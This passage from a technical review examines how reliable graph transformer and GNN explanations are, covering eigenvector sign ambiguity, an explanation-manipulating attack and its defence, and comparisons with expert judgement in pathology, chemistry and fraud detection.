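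Dwivedi and Bresson flip the signs of the eigenvectors at random during training, which encourages the network to give the same output either way. If it learned to do so perfectly, gradient × input would be stable too. For a term such as $0.4p^2$, the gradient changes sign along with $p$, so their product is 0.2 whether $p$ is 0.5 or −0.5. But random flips don't guarantee that the network will learn this, and it has many combinations of signs to learn to handle. *Laplacian Canonization* (2023) notes that $k$ eigenvectors allow $2^k$ combinations, or 256 for eight eigenvectors.

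Taking absolute values would remove the sign ambiguity but give the same coordinate to nodes at opposite ends of a graph. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (2020) found that random sign flips gave better predictions with GatedGCN, a message-passing network. SignNet, from *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022), processes both versions of each eigenvector $v$ and adds the results, $\phi(v) + \phi(-v)$. The sum is the same for either sign, so the network's output can't depend on the sign.

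Repeated eigenvalues are harder to handle because they leave more than the eigenvectors' signs undetermined. For acetic acid, one valid eigenvector assigns 0.71 to the methyl carbon, −0.71 to the carbonyl oxygen and 0 to the hydroxyl oxygen. Another, for the same eigenvalue, assigns 0 to the methyl carbon and 0.71 and −0.71 to the two oxygens. The hydroxyl oxygen's gradient × input score for this coordinate must be zero with the first eigenvector, whatever the network has learned, but can be nonzero with the second.

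*On the Stability of Expressive Positional Encodings for Graphs* (2023) calls a network basis invariant if its output doesn't depend on which eigenvectors it receives. For such a network, adding up an atom's scores over all coordinates that share an eigenvalue removes the problem. Early graph transformers, including TokenGT and the model by Dwivedi and Bresson, don't guarantee basis invariance.

*A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) confirms that these ambiguities can produce different outputs for the same graph. It covers only predictions, so the typical effect on attributions remains unmeasured. The effect on attention can be extreme, as in Bismuth's ring of identical atoms. Random-walk encodings and Graphormer's path lengths have no arbitrary signs, so they avoid the problem.

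### Deliberate attacks

An attacker may try to change an explanation without changing the prediction, for instance to hide that a loan decision depended on a particular connection. Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, designed GXAttack to do this to PGExplainer. GXAttack assumes full access to the model and the explainer. It gives every possible edge a probability of being added or deleted and adjusts these probabilities by gradient ascent to keep the prediction similar while making the explanation as different as possible. It then samples a small set of changes.

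They tested the attack on a two-layer GCN with seven synthetic datasets. The table shows the results for a graph of about 300 nodes, where PGExplainer's overlap with the planted explanation was 0.641 before any changes.

| Change to the graph | Edges changed | Overlap afterwards | Predicted labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GXAttack | 5.6 | 0.375 | 0.2% |
| Random flips | 15 | 0.638 | 1.1% |
| Random rewiring near the node | 16 | 0.045 | 19.9% |

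Across all seven datasets, the attack changed about three to seven edges and lowered the overlap by 0.09 to 0.27. It also worked on explainers it wasn't designed for. On one dataset, GNNExplainer's overlap fell from 0.711 to 0.397.

These numbers probably overstate how fragile the explainers are. Li and colleagues included an explainer that picks edges at random, and its overlap also fell by 44%, from 0.170 to 0.096, the same relative drop as GNNExplainer's. The attack can't mislead an explainer that picks at random, so part of the drop must have another cause. The added edges may enlarge the neighbourhood from which explainers choose, which would make the planted edges harder to pick. But on most of the other datasets, PGExplainer lost a larger share of its overlap than the random explainer did, so the attack does seem to affect the explanations themselves.

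The model's behaviour also changed more than can be seen from the labels. The probability of the original class moved by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, and some of the new explanations may correctly reflect that change.

The cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the attack adds to the uncertainty because it was 0.975 on this dataset, which would normally indicate high stability. The overlap score fell by 0.27, but it could have fallen by at most 0.05 if both measures compared the same selected edges, so they must use different edges or scores. Li and colleagues warn that cosine similarity doesn't track the success of the attack.

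*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) proposes a defence that divides a graph into parts, obtains a prediction and an explanation for each, and combines them by voting. An attack that changes a limited number of edges can affect only a limited number of votes, so there is a provable bound on how much the explanation can change.

GXAttack has not been shown to work on models with global attention. It would need a workaround for Graphormer, whose shortest-path calculation blocks the gradients the attack uses. Models that use Laplacian eigenvectors may be easier targets. An attacker who controls the preprocessing could try all 256 sign combinations of eight eigenvectors and keep the one whose explanation best suits their purpose, without changing any edges.

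## Whether explanations match expert judgement and help people

A stable explanation can still be useless to a pathologist or a fraud analyst. The easiest test is to show the explanation to an expert and ask whether it looks reasonable. A stricter test measures how much the explanation overlaps with the parts of the input that an expert has marked as relevant. Both tests measure whether the explanation is plausible to experts. To show that it is useful, an experiment must find that people make better decisions with it than without it.

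### GraphCAM: from tissue patches to a heatmap

*A graph-transformer for whole slide image classification* (Zheng, Gindra and colleagues, 2022) compares a graph transformer's explanations with a pathologist's annotations. The model classifies microscope slides as normal lung tissue or one of two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma.

A digitised slide can exceed a gigabyte, so the researchers first cut it into patches of 512 by 512 pixels and discard those that are mostly background. They trained an image network on about 1.8 million unlabelled patches and use it to convert each remaining patch into a vector. The patches become the nodes of a graph, and edges connect each patch to up to eight surrounding patches. A graph convolutional layer then mixes each patch's vector with those of its neighbours.

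The slides used for training had a median of 1,277 patches, and some had several thousand. Attention between all pairs of patches can take too much memory at that size, so a pooling layer merges the patches into far fewer clusters (80 to 120 in the settings the researchers compared). A three-layer transformer then applies global attention to these clusters and an extra classification token, which provides the prediction. The transformer has no positional encodings, so any information about tissue layout has to come from the earlier layers. The model's accuracy was 91% in cross-validation and 82% on slides from another source.

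GraphCAM, the explanation method, starts with the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues, which weights attention by its gradient and relevance. The published GraphCAM formula leaves out their step of setting negative values to zero. The result is a score for each cluster and each class, which GraphCAM then has to convert into scores for patches. The pooling layer has already calculated a matrix $S$, where $S_{ik}$ is the share of patch $i$ that belongs to cluster $k$. GraphCAM uses the same shares in reverse. The paper gives no explicit formula for this step, but the natural reading is

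$$c_i = \sum_k S_{ik}\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the relevance of cluster $k$ and $c_i$ is the score of patch $i$. If a patch belongs 90% to a cluster with a relevance of 0.8 and 10% to one with a relevance of 0.2, its score is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The final step places the patch scores at their positions on the slide to form a heatmap.

This makes the heatmap coarser than it looks. With 1,277 patches and 100 clusters, an average cluster covers about 13 patches, and patches with the same shares get the same score whatever they contain. The conversion also ignores how much each patch's vector contributed to its cluster and doesn't trace relevance back through the graph convolution. The smoothing may help the heatmap match a pathologist's marks, because pathologists also outline whole regions.

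### Twenty slides and one pathologist

One pathologist, a co-author of the paper, annotated 20 slides from the external dataset, ten for each type of cancer. The annotations distinguished features such as tumour subtypes, dead tissue and cartilage, but the researchers merged them into tumour and non-tumour. They then applied a threshold to each heatmap to get a yes-or-no map, and calculated its intersection over union with the annotations. This is the same overlap score as for planted motifs, but it compares areas instead of edges. The best overlap for each slide averaged 0.817 ± 0.165.

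Choosing the best threshold separately for each slide raises this figure, because the choice relies on the pathologist's annotations. In Zheng and colleagues' two examples, the best threshold was 0.6 for one slide (an overlap of 0.857) and 0.2 for the other (0.733). As a hypothetical example, suppose one slide has an overlap of 0.85 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.65 at 0.2, while another has 0.55 and 0.75. The mean of the best values is 0.80, but using either threshold for both slides gives a mean of 0.70. A hospital would have to fix the threshold in advance, since new slides come without annotations. Zheng and colleagues report that the overlap stayed fairly consistent as the threshold varied, which would limit the increase, but they don't give the mean overlap with the same threshold for every slide.

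The result also lacks a baseline. If a tumour fills 70% of the tissue on a slide, highlighting all the tissue gives an overlap of 0.70. If one of the tested thresholds is low enough to highlight all the tissue, the best overlap will be at least 0.70, however poor the heatmap is. Knowing the tumours' share of the tissue would therefore help show how much of the 0.817 is due to GraphCAM. A second pathologist's annotations would also help, because two experts would not draw identical outlines. The paper is also unclear about how the slides were chosen, describing a random selection in one passage and selection by the pathologist in another.

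Zheng and colleagues present class-specific maps as a major advantage of GraphCAM, for example in rare tumours that contain both adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The overlap test can't confirm this because it only separates tumour from non-tumour. A heatmap that highlights any kind of tumour would score just as well as one that shows why the model predicted one cancer type over the other.

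The maps were less helpful when the model was wrong. Zheng and colleagues show two slides on which it confused the two cancers, and caution that the maps for such errors may not be interpretable. About 18% of predictions on the external dataset were wrong, and these are the cases where a pathologist most needs an explanation. A confusing map might be a sign of an error, but only if maps for correct predictions are reliably clearer, which the study didn't test.

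Even a high overlap would not prove that the maps are faithful, and a faithful map could have a low overlap. If the model recognised a cancer from a distinctive tenth of the tumour, a faithful map would have an overlap of only 0.10 with the full outline. The researchers could have tested faithfulness by removing the highlighted patches and measuring the change in the prediction. They found that the maps highlighted the same regions across five training runs, but they showed only two slides as examples and reported no measure of similarity.

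Other work on tissue images relies on visual comparison alone. *Deformable Attention Graph Representation Learning for Histopathology Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2025) presents an attention-based graph model and compares its heatmaps with pathologists' annotations of a stomach condition. It describes the model's heatmaps as the most accurate of four on representative slides. Such a comparison depends heavily on which slides the researchers choose to show.

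### Known toxic and active groups

For molecules, researchers can compare an explanation with chemical groups known to be toxic or to bind to a protein. *Enhancing Model Learning and Interpretation using Multiple Molecular Graph Representations* (Kengkanna and Ohue, 2023) makes this comparison for a message-passing network that uses attention only in its readout. An extra node attends to every atom, and these attention weights serve as the explanation.

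On a dataset of 6,512 compounds tested for mutagenicity, Kengkanna and Ohue collected the fragments that received unusually high attention in compounds the network classified as mutagenic. These included nitro and nitroso groups, three-membered rings containing an atom other than carbon, and chlorine, all of which appear in a published list of warning signs. But each contains an atom other than carbon and hydrogen, so a rule that highlights all such atoms would have found them too. They don't report how often such a rule, or a random choice, would match the list.

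The researchers also compared attention with how individual drugs bind to proteins. For troglitazone, which inhibits the enzyme CYP2C8, three of the four versions of the model highlighted an oxygen that can form a hydrogen bond through nearby water. For umibecestat, which inhibits beta-secretase 1, no version clearly highlighted the nitrogen most responsible for binding. The researchers still count this case as a relative success because the models highlighted other parts of the same ring, including an oxygen that interacts with water. Almost any result can be counted as a success if partial matches are accepted and the criteria aren't fixed in advance. The researchers also rescaled the attention weights so that the most attended atom in each graph always scores 1, which means every molecule has a highlighted atom.

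*Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (Lopes Almeida and Pöhner, 2026) provides the missing chance rates, again for message-passing networks. The study split molecules into fragments and checked whether the fragment with the highest integrated-gradients score contained a known binding group. On 148 molecules from BACE, the dataset of beta-secretase 1 inhibitors, it did in 28% to 41% of cases, depending on whether the network received fragments or atoms. A random fragment would match 19% of the time.

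The match rate that Lopes Almeida and Pöhner found depended heavily on how they calculated it. Adding up the same atom scores in four reasonable ways gave rates from 22% to 43%. Some matches were also impossible because the fragmentation procedure always split the group that a chemist would name first, which is present in 52% of the molecules. When they ignored the fragments and scored atoms directly, the median AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than random.

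Results for their second enzyme, PTR1, show that explanations can match known binding groups even when a model predicts poorly. The top fragment contained a known binding group in 18 of 23 test molecules, the highest number possible after fragmentation and about three times the chance rate. The networks had some ability to rank the molecules, but every network trained on this enzyme had a larger squared error than a model that always predicts the same value.

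A match rate above chance suggests that the scores aren't pure noise. It doesn't show that the network uses the group as a chemist would, because the group may simply be large or common among the active molecules. A mismatch doesn't show that the explanation is wrong either, as the oxygen-counting network illustrates. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner deliberately left graph transformers out of their study. Repeating it on a model such as Ligandformer, whose atom maps come from global attention, would show whether those maps match known groups more often than they would by chance.

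### Fraud analysts and graph transformers

In *xFraud*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared explanations with the judgement of several experts. Their detector predicts whether an eBay transaction is fraudulent, using a graph that links transactions to buyers, email addresses, payment methods and shipping addresses. It is a local graph transformer, because it computes queries, keys and values and applies a softmax over each node's neighbours. Its published formula is unusual in that it adds the query and key terms instead of multiplying them. Taken literally, this makes a node's attention weights independent of its query, because the query term is the same for every neighbour and cancels out in the softmax.

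Rao and colleagues selected 41 transactions, 18 of them fraudulent, along with the nodes and edges connected to each. Five experts rated how important each node was to the prediction, from 0 to 2, with at least two experts per node. The researchers scored each edge by averaging the ratings of its two end nodes. They then ran a modified GNNExplainer and measured what share of its top edges were also among the experts' top edges.

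They made the same comparison for 13 centrality measures, which score edges by their position in the graph without using the detector. Edge betweenness, for example, counts the shortest paths that pass through an edge.

| Edge scores | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.445 | 0.692 | 0.921 |
| Edge betweenness | **0.469** | **0.718** | 0.923 |
| Degree | 0.464 | 0.716 | **0.924** |
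| Random | 0.127 | 0.454 | 0.791 |

On average, GNNExplainer shared 2.2 of its top five edges with the experts, compared with 0.6 for random scores. The top-five comparison is the most informative, because even random scores reached 0.791 for the top 25, probably because many graphs had few edges to choose from.

Rao and colleagues see strong agreement between the explainer and the experts, but the centrality measures agreed with the experts just as well, with top-five scores from 0.441 to 0.469. Agreement with the experts therefore doesn't show whether an explanation reflects the detector or only the graph's shape. The detector was also wrong about 14 of the 41 transactions, and a faithful explanation of a mistake need not match an expert's reasoning. The experts did not fully agree with each other either. Their average agreement score was 0.53, where random ratings would give about 0, and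 scores for individual pairs ranged from 0.31 to 0.77.

The researchers then combined GNNExplainer's scores with edge betweenness, choosing the weights on 21 of the graphs to fit the experts' ratings. On the other 20, the better of two combined versions matched 0.4555 of the experts' top five edges, compared with 0.4554 for edge betweenness alone. The gain was larger for the top ten edges, where the two versions scored 0.79 and 0.81 and betweenness scored 0.78. Because edge betweenness doesn't depend on the detector, adding it could make an explanation more plausible but less faithful to the detector.

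In one of Rao and colleagues' case studies, the detector gave a legitimate transaction a fraud probability of 0.972, and the explanation highlighted its link to a shipping address that many fraudulent transactions had used. eBay's investigators concluded that the account was not fraudulent. An analyst who saw the explanation might notice that the high score came from the address, or might be persuaded to block an honest customer. Rao and colleagues argue that their explanations assist analysts, but they didn't measure analysts' decisions.

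*SEFraud* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fraud detector in use at the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. Its local graph transformer learns one mask over edges and another over node features, such as a customer's overdue balance. Training rewards masks that lead to correct predictions when applied and to wrong ones when their weights are made negative. The model produces an explanation in 0.4 milliseconds, compared with about seven seconds for GNNExplainer, so a bank could explain every alert.

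Experts from the bank checked 100 customers or debts that the model had flagged as fraudulent, and found the explanations logical and consistent with their business knowledge. One explanation consisted of an ownership link to a known fraudster, a low behavioural score and a large overdue balance. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 explanations the experts accepted or how they rated them. The experts also saw no alternative explanations, and a list of overdue debts and links to fraudsters might seem logical for any flagged customer, regardless of what the model had based its prediction on.

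The 100 cases seem to come from a synthetic dataset made to resemble the bank's records. When Li and colleagues later tested the model on real data, each month of data had about 86,000 nodes but only 18,000 edges. Those edges can connect at most 36,000 nodes, so at least 50,000 had no edge that could explain a prediction. The paper's numerical tests of the edge masks, on synthetic graphs with planted motifs, used a GCN instead of the graph transformer.

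### Ratings and preferences

Several studies have asked people to rate or choose between explanations of graph neural networks, though not specifically of graph transformers. In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), participants saw a sentence from a film review and its sentiment, then chose the best of several explanations drawn as graphs of words. The instructions defined a good explanation as concise, informative and the rational cause of the sentiment, and suggested that the best explanation for "is more of an ordeal than an amusement" highlights "ordeal". Participants were therefore judging why the sentence is negative rather than why the network classified it as negative.

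*GnnXemplar* (2025) compares two explanation formats. Participants answered five questions, each offering a subgraph and a written rule to explain how the same model recognises a class. The paper notes that a drawing of a subgraph can't show a node's 128 features, whereas text can mention the relevant ones. This limits any subgraph explanation of a citation or fraud network, where the features may matter more than the edges. But a preference for one format doesn't show that it helps people understand the model better.

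*GraphXAIN* (2024) turns explanations into written narratives. In its user study, participants rated three methods on eight questions about qualities such as trust, satisfaction and how convincing the explanation was. Three quarters of the participants were academic machine learning researchers and the rest worked in industry, so their ratings may not match those of chemists or doctors.

*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) comes closer to testing understanding. Its participants, who had experience with Google Scholar, saw a full graph, an explanatory subgraph and two counterfactuals for each of five nodes. They rated how well the subgraph reproduced the network's prediction. These ratings still measure participants' impressions, whereas a direct test would show people explanations for some graphs and then count how often they correctly predict the network's output for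 new ones.

### Testing decisions

Studies of other kinds of models offer designs for testing whether explanations help people. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants decided whether to lend money to applicants. One group saw only an AI recommendation, and another also saw the predicted outcome of each option. After a training phase with feedback, the study measured how often participants chose correctly and how often they followed a wrong recommendation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) also separates the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction alone. It notes that people prefer and trust explainable AI, but treats the claim that it improves their decisions as a hypothesis to be tested separately.

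We know of no comparable experiment with a graph transformer's explanations in chemistry, medicine or fraud detection. The xFraud and SEFraud detectors would suit one well, because analysts already review their alerts and investigations eventually establish whether many of the cases were fraud.

Such an experiment would have to count separately how many correct and how many wrong predictions people accept. Suppose a detector classifies 80 of 100 transactions correctly. With only its predictions, analysts accept 70 of the 80 correct ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide 80 cases correctly. With explanations, they accept 76 of the correct predictions and 17 of the wrong ones. They accept 93 predictions instead of 80, which looks like greater trust, but they decide only 79 cases correctly.

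The experiment should also include a group that receives edges ranked by centrality, shown in the same format as the real explanations. In the eBay study, centrality matched the experts' ratings as well as GNNExplainer did. If centrality rankings also improved decisions as much as the explanations did, the benefit would come from a clearer view of the graph rather than information about the model.
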